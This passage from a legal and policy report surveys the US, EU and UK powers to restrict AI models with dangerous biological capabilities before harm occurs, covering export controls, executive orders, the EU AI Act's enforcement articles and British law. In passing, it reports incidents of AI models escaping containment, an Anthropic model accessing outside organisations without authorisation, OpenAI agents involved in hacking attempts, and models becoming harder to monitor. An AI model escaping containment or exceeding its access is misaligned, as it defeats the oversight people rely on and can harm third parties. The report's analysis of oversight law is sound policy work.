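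The government might avoid the argument about items by using another set of rules. BIS also restricts certain activities by Americans and American companies, and its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* states that these limits apply even when the item involved is not subject to the export regulations. The government could try to treat running a model for a foreign weapons maker as a restricted activity, but it would probably need to connect the company's service to a particular weapons effort, and an uplift trial cannot establish that connection.

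Under Section 744.4, a developer must also have a licence, even without a letter from BIS, if it knows that an item it is exporting will be used for biological weapons. A developer would not learn this about any customer from a trial in which volunteers perform better with a model, so the finding alone would not trigger this duty.

None of these export provisions could stop Americans from using the model in the United States. An export needs a foreign destination or a foreign recipient, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms that the rule on releases inside the country does not cover US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A company that verified its users' nationality could obey an identical order and go on serving its American customers, even one who was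 planning to make a pathogen in the United States.

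## Other United States powers to act before harm

Export controls cannot stop Americans from using a model at home, so officials would need another way to restrict its use within the country. So far the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary requests. Several older statutes contain compulsory powers, but none of them fits a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has not yet done so.

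### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

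The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

This is a capability trigger, but it leads only to an invitation. By its own terms, section 3 of the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers and gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. Anthropic could not have relied on the clause to defeat the export controls imposed ten days later.

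The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. Thirty days would certainly be short for assessing biological risks, since participants in the 2025 laboratory trial in Cambridge worked for eight weeks before the analysis.

The order has a cyber benchmark but no biological one. A general-purpose model good at both hacking and virology might reach government testers because of its hacking ability, and they could also examine its biological capabilities if the terms of access allowed. A model that excelled only at biology would not qualify. Its developer could still go to CAISI, but the testing agreements described by the Congressional Research Service, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not include every frontier company.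 Anthropic's June promise of early access does not bind other developers.

### Licensing by request

The government was influencing releases before the framework was due, including OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it.

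The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and the export order against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. The Center adds that because the rules are secret, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party's committee early access before an election. It still wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, but with authority from Congress and subject to disclosure and judicial review.

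Later reporting supports part of this account. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He did not name the models or explain what legal power, if any, officials had used. Unlike the Center, he thought the arrangement was sensible.

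The term "licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies but misdescribes their legal position. A developer that ignored a request under the order and released its model would not break any rule in the order. Officials would have to find a compulsory power and might have to defend it in court. However, a company that is refused a licence usually gets a decision it can appeal, and OpenAI received no such decision.

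### The White House Accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

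None of these reported steps is a promise to tell the government when a dangerous capability is found. An auditor might find one while checking a company's controls, but auditors normally report to the client. The January standards could add a duty to notify officials, but it would be voluntary unless Congress or an agency made it law.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. No AI law required them to report the findings, and they judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

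The NSA then asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three stopped, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause, and it cites with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to the statement, the companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks.

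Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. That may change, because the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Under a first-look rule, a finding would itself trigger a duty to report, and federal law now has no such duty for biology. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

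Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. If clearances were required, foreign cryptographers at American companies might also lose access to their own results.

The episode suggests what might happen after a biological finding. The companies volunteered the information, the agency asked them to stop, and the public learned of the weaknesses only on 2 December. A developer that received a similar call about a virology result could refuse, but it would have to guess how officials might respond.

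### Four powers that could compel a developer

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put defence orders first, when he considers this necessary for the national defence. It also lets the government demand information, and President Biden relied on that power for his 2023 reporting rule. No court ruled on whether the Act allowed the rule, and a later president could try the same thing.

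Using the Act to stop a model would be much harder, because the Act is mainly meant to get things made and delivered. Officials could argue that allocating a service includes reserving a model for approved users. But before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A dangerous chatbot presents the opposite problem to scarcity, because too many people can get it. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so a developer's lawyers would first check that the power was still in force.

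The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 is the basis for most US economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can act on such a threat before any harm occurs. For biology, an emergency may already exist, because in 1994 President Clinton declared one over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and his successors kept renewing it.

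The main obstacle is that the Act requires a foreign connection. If an American company offers a model to Americans and the feared attacker is also American, the Act hardly seems to apply. The government could point to the company's foreign customers or shareholders, but that would turn a sanctions law into a general power over domestic business. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which Legion LegalTech invoked against the June export order. Two federal courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would scrutinise any new use of it.

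Under the **Invention Secrecy Act** of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosing it would harm national security. The agency can base that conclusion on what the invention can do, before anyone has misused it. An order can last up to a year, the government can renew it, and breaking it is a crime.

But the process starts with a patent application. AI companies can keep their training methods and model weights as trade secrets, and a mathematical weakness in a cipher ordinarily cannot be patented. A secrecy order also restricts disclosure of the invention described in the application, and would not obviously prevent a company from running a model on its own servers and selling the answers. In 1978 the government imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin,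 and withdrew it within months after public protest.

The government could also ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop a release. It would normally have to show that it was likely to win its case, that irreparable harm was likely without the order, and that the balance of interests favoured the order. An uplift trial could be important evidence of future harm, but the government would also have to identify a law that the developer was breaking or about to break.

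For biology, the nearest such law is the federal ban on biological weapons. It expressly lets the government seek an injunction against prohibited conduct, including preparation and attempts, so a judge can act before an attack. The ban covers people who knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who knowingly help a foreign state or organisation do so. A developer that sells a general-purpose model and tries to block weapons requests does neither, even if its own tests show that the blocks sometimes fail. The government's case would be stronger if the developer knew that a particular customer was building a weapon and kept serving it.

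| Power | Trigger | Is capability enough? | Main obstacle to stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Need of the national defence | Probably, for demanding information | Congress designed it to secure supplies |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Possibly, if the threat is foreign | Needs a foreign property interest; exempts informational materials |
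| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent application whose disclosure would harm national security | Yes, for secrecy | No application, no order |
| Federal injunction | Actual or threatened breach of a law | No, only as evidence | No federal law bans releasing a dangerous model |

### The First Amendment and *United States v. Progressive*

A developer could also object that an order restricts speech. American courts presume that orders forbidding speech in advance, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

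The government did better eight years later in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and used only interviews and public sources. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, prohibited publication of the disputed technical material. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. In AI evaluation terms, he acted before any harm because of possible uplift to a skilled and well-funded group.

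Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, whereas the government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private person works it out, and it lets the government ask for an injunction. No comparable statute makes biological knowledge secret from the moment someone discovers it. A model that revealed how to design a nuclear weapon would therefore be legally easier to restrain than one that revealed how to make a virus.

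The decision is a weak precedent even for nuclear secrets. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, so the appeals court never ruled on the merits, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Soghoian objects to the NSA's plans on similar grounds, arguing that restraining one publisher achieves little if others can find the information.

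Judges have not settled how far any of this applies to an AI model. Publishing a cryptographic result is plainly speech, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to classify because people use them to run a system and can't read them as an explanation. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. An order requiring a company to verify customers or block certain biology questions would probably be easier for the government to defend than one banning a paper about the model.

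Informal requests can raise the same issue. Since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963, courts have been willing to treat official threats as censorship even without a formal order. A company that freely agrees to delay publication has not been restrained, so a developer challenging the NSA's request on this ground would need evidence of a threat. None appears in the published accounts.

### Whether a state can stop a model

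California and New York cannot halt a model under their frontier AI laws merely because it is dangerous, but their attorneys general have older powers to ask a court to stop unlawful or fraudulent business practices. If a developer lied to customers about its test results, either state might obtain an order against the false statements, and perhaps against using them to sell the model.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for something much broader when he sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The suit names five OpenAI entities as defendants (Florida Attorney General, 2026). The claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The case was in federal court for part of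 the summer, until a judge there returned it to the state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, September 2026).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and prohibit OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy, according to Stan (2026), in *“Stop calling it safe”: Florida seeks temporary injunction on OpenAI*. Uthmeier's position, as Walker and Lotz (2026) summarise it in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, is that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. In the motion, he also uses the company's public calls for regulation against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

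Florida is relying on incidents as well as capability. Stan lists the incidents in the filing, which include the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites, all involving OpenAI's agents. A state with only an unpublished virology result would have a weaker case. Florida's consumer law allows an injunction against a likely future violation, so the state need not wait for an injury, but the violation must be an unfair or deceptive practice. Public nuisance law might also cover a threatened danger, though courts are usually reluctant to act unless the harm is close to certain.

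The request to halt development is the most vulnerable part of the motion. A judge can easily connect an order about advertising or children's accounts to Florida consumers. But OpenAI, which is based in California, could argue that a Florida court should not supervise how it trains models in California, and that an order against all new models goes far beyond any deception the state can prove. No court appears to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

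## European Union powers to act before harm

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act against a model because it is dangerous, even before anyone is hurt. The American state laws on frontier AI let attorneys general seek penalties when a developer breaks a rule, but they don't let any official restrict a model because it is dangerous. The Commission can demand a developer's test results, test the model itself, and request that the developer reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information but had not publicly told any developer to restrict a model.

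The Commission acts through its AI Office. Orrick (2024) describes the Commission's jurisdiction over these models as exclusive, so a national regulator cannot use the same rules to withdraw a model from the market. An AI Office official who learned of a dangerous biological capability would use Articles 90 to 93, and the Commission could impose fines under Article 101. None of these articles requires harm to have happened first.

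### An alert from the scientific panel

The case might begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's copy of the Act, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. A risk shown by an uplift trial on a model that Europeans can use would probably be concrete enough, unlike a general worry about AI and biology.

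The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The panel may rely on information it gathered itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the developer's Model Report. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission may respond by using its other powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Officials can also start without an alert from the panel, and for now they may have to. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, and its members were still deciding the scope of their first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

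### A request for information

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that a developer must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach or a danger, so it could routinely ask every developer of a model with systemic risk for all the model's biological test results.

The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline for answering, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

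This power partly makes up for the lack of a duty to report a finding on its own. A company that has not disclosed an uplift trial has not necessarily broken any rule, but it risks a fine if it omits the trial when answering a direct question.

### An evaluation with access to the model

The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. It may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk category to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. This second ground doesn't require a prior information request. If the model is below the computing threshold, the Commission would first have to designate it as a systemic-risk model.

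The AI Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation. The Board is not expected to meet again until early March (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so in an urgent case officials could presumably write to the members instead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. In biology evaluations, officials could use these rules to insist on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, which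 private evaluators can only negotiate for. But an American company might be unable to comply if the US government had imposed an export order like the one of June 2026.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make it harder to appoint evaluators in biology, where some of the most experienced learned by testing models for the companies.

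### Dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. In a dialogue about measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a company that found a dangerous biological capability in its model might offer to restrict the model to verified laboratories until it had built better safeguards. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

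Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly. However, Article 101 doesn't expressly list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine.

### What Article 93 requires before a withdrawal

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

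- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation, if an Article 92 evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The test in point (b) is the closest the Act comes to a capability trigger. For a concern to be "substantiated", officials need evidence, which an uplift trial could supply, but they don't have to prove that an attack is likely. Systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, but the risk must be large enough to matter across the EU. Help with making a contagious virus would easily meet that condition, while help with a poison that could kill a handful of people might not. A developer that broke no rules, ran excellent tests and reported them honestly could still be asked to mitigate the risk.

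The Act doesn't say how much uplift makes a concern serious, so a mixed result like that of Gupta and colleagues would be as open to dispute in the EU as in California.

Point (b) also depends on the Commission's own evaluation. An alarming result in a developer's Model Report would not be enough on its own, however good the science. The evaluation could add weeks of delay, but Article 92 doesn't prescribe a method, so officials might only need to repeat the most important part of the developer's test. That can take days for a question set, but much longer for a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge.

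Point (a) covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with technical documentation, copyright, training-data summaries and the appointment of an EU representative. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate a model and mitigate its systemic risks. If a developer had never tested for biological risk, the Commission could not use point (a) to make it do so. It could run its own evaluation and then use point (b), or fine the developer for breaching Article 55. The drafters may have meant point (b) to cover all systemic risk, but the Commission would then have to do the evaluation that the developer neglected.

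Point (c) is the hardest to interpret, because it allows the most drastic measures and sets no test beyond "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a model without first evaluating it or finding a breach. The text supports this reading, since points (a) and (b) state their own conditions and point (c) does not. But it would be odd if officials needed more evidence to request a better filter than to request a withdrawal. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect evidence at least as strong as point (b) requires, and an explanation of why milder measures would not work. The Commission would therefore have good reason to evaluate a model before requesting its withdrawal.

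### Why a request is binding

The Commission makes requests under Article 93, but Article 101 lets it fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. It can also fine developers for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models, for not answering an information request properly, or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

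Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU courts. It could probably challenge the original request too, since ignoring it has legal consequences, but both stay in force unless a judge suspends them. Article 101 provides no daily penalties for continued refusal, and the Commission has no technical means of switching off a model that runs on a company's servers. A rich enough developer could in theory keep selling and accept the fine, though it would risk another.

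| Step | Legal test | Must the developer have broken a rule? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | No | None |
| Information request (91) | Information needed to assess compliance | No | Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation (92) | Insufficient information on compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | No | Commission sets the deadline for access |
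| Mitigation (93(1)(b)) | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | No | Normally at least 10 working days to respond first |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (93(1)(c)) | Necessary and appropriate | Not stated | Normally at least 10 working days to respond first |
| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgent risk of serious damage | Yes, on a first view of the evidence | None stated in the article |
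| Fine (101) | Intentional or negligent breach or refusal | Yes | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

### Acting urgently

The ten working days in the table come from the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, which Article 94 extends to developers of general-purpose models. In an urgent case, the Commission can waive this period and hear the developer afterwards. Even so, an information request, a consultation of the Board, an evaluation and a hearing would probably take several months if officials carried them out one after another.

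The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets it act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Under Article 5(3), these measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

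A dangerous capability is therefore not enough for an interim order, although it may be enough for the Commission to require mitigation under Article 93. This difference may matter little in practice. If a model gave strong help with a pathogen and its safeguards were easy to bypass, the Commission could argue that the developer had apparently breached its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk. That argument would be much weaker against a developer that found the problem itself, limited access and told the AI Office the same day.

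A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, expressly provides for such measures, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not. The Commission added the power in a regulation that is supposed to set out detailed procedures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that in *Camera Care* (1980) the Court of Justice accepted that it had an implied power to order interim measures in competition law. No court has ruled on this question for AI.

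### The first requests

The European Commission calls informal technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers, which include restriction, withdrawal and recall, if the dialogues prove insufficient. The AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), carried by Digital Journal, says that EU officials have also cited these powers when defending the Act as strong enough, and mentions "massive fines or even bans".

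The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux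 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October the Commission turned to specific incidents: the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials, with questions from the scientific panel, asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, they also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

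Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still at the Article 91 stage. It might move faster on a biological finding it considered urgent, but it has not yet shown that it can.

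### Models not yet on the EU market

The October requests started a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent has only escaped.

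An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Whichever side is right about escapes, the official's position would prevent the AI Office from acting on most biological findings before release. In an uplift trial, volunteers use the model under supervision and nothing escapes. If the AI Office will not enforce the rules during testing, it could not order the developer to act on the result until the model reached the market. The position is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which a developer's duties begin with the main training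 run.

The wording of the powers also makes them hard to use before a model is released. They apply to providers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A start-up that has released nothing in the EU is not a provider. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of their existing models, but that doesn't clearly bring every model in their laboratories under the Act. Withdrawal and recall make sense only for a released model. The interim power to prevent a model from becoming available fits better, since it could include stopping a launch, but it too applies only to a provider that appears to have infringed the Act.

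Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission has a reasonable case for doing so when a company has notified it of a model meant for the EU, or when a new version comes from the same training run as a model already on sale. The case is weak for a model that the company intends to keep in San Francisco.

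The AI Office's power to request information is probably broader than its power to restrict models. The October questions concerned events during testing, and both companies answered them. The Office can ask an established provider about an internal biological trial if the result bears on the safety of the provider's released models. It might then learn of a dangerous model without being able to stop anyone from using it.

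### Who would do the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Few can be specialists in virology, because the unit must also cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, and that the 2026 amendments to the Act gave the AI Office more responsibilities.

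Pour Demain and two other organisations have since urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, up to removing models from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations. In a biological case, the AI Office would probably rely on the developer's own experiments and test only the most important claims, because its unit is so small.

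### Export control as a national fallback

Member states have another power outside the AI Act. National authorities apply the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most controls apply to items on a common list, but Article 4 also lets an authority require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that it is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like the American is-informed letter, this notice can go to a single company before any harm occurs.

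The catch-all concerns the intended use of an export, so a high uplift score would not normally trigger it. The authority would need some reason to connect a customer or destination with weapons. An exporter that knows of such a connection must notify the authority. Article 9 may suit a capability finding better, because it lets a member state restrict exports of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control advanced chipmaking equipment.

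Under either article, a government would have to show that the model is a dual-use item. The regulation covers electronic transfers and making software or technology available online to people outside the EU, so sending weights out of the EU could plausibly count. Answering a foreign user's questions is less clearly covered. Neither article could stop a company from offering the model to people in France or Germany, or would apply to an American developer serving customers in Asia from servers in the United States. The articles would matter most for a European developer such as Mistral AI, or for weights stored in Europe.

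A Dutch dispute in 2012 shows how far a national authority may go to control the export of biological knowledge. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. He wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript out of the EU. The government didn't need the catch-all for unlisted items, because the virus and the technology for developing or producing it were already on the EU's control list.

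Fouchier objected that his work was basic scientific research, which the rules exempt. He applied for the licence under protest in April, received it within days, and published the paper in June. Erasmus MC went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, finding that the work had a practical aim and so was not exempt. In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government could require a licence.

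## Reporting and powers to act in the United Kingdom

A developer that finds a dangerous biological capability in its model has no legal duty to tell anyone in the UK government. Officials at AISI test many frontier models, so they may well hear of it, but they cannot make the developer act. To restrict the model, ministers or inspectors would have to use older laws on emergencies, arms exports, company takeovers and workplace safety. The emergency and workplace laws could arguably apply before anyone is hurt, but they would be hard to enforce against an American company running its model on American servers.

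### No frontier AI law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but Parliament has passed no such law, and ministers do not appear to have introduced a bill devoted to frontier AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, twice introduced a bill to create an AI authority, but it did not pass.

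The UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee lists ten gaps, including that developers have no general duty to report incidents and that no authority has a dedicated power to halt a model's deployment. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers have struggled to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

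### What a developer must report now

Some British reporting duties apply before anyone is hurt. Under the workplace accident regulations of 2013, an employer must report an accident that could have released a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness. A laboratory running a hands-on uplift trial might therefore have to report a near miss with a dangerous microbe, but it would not have to report a finding that the AI model had made its volunteers much better at growing one.

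Counter-terrorism law comes closer to requiring a warning. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence by failing, without a reasonable excuse, to tell the police about information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. If a developer in London saw a customer using its model to plan a poisoning for a political cause, it would probably have to tell the police at once, even though nobody had been hurt. An uplift result alone would not normally trigger this duty, because it does not indicate that anyone is planning an attack.

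Voluntary promises don't fill the gap. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which the UK co-hosted, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to give "trusted actors", such as their "respective home governments", safety information that they could not publish. An American developer could therefore keep this promise by telling the US government without telling the UK government.

### What became of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

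The bill that comes closest to regulating AI developers is mainly about protecting hospitals, energy companies and other essential services from cyberattacks. It began in the Commons in November 2025 and reached the Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, as Business Quarter reported in *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was therefore not yet law in early December.

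Under the bill, regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notifications. The duty would cover some significant incidents that affect the security of a system without interrupting a service, so it could apply without harm to the public.

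Reporting under the bill would still depend on an incident. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the aim was to make providers of essential services report "more forms of harmful cyber incident". The bill's definition of an incident includes events merely "capable of having" an adverse effect, a phrase that the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones tried to narrow to "likely to have". Even the broader wording would not cover a virology test, because it requires an event that could affect a computer system.

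It was also unclear whether AI developers would have these duties. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included generative AI models. Companies such as Google already have duties under the existing cyber regulations as cloud computing providers, but those duties concern the security of their cloud services, not the biological knowledge in their models.

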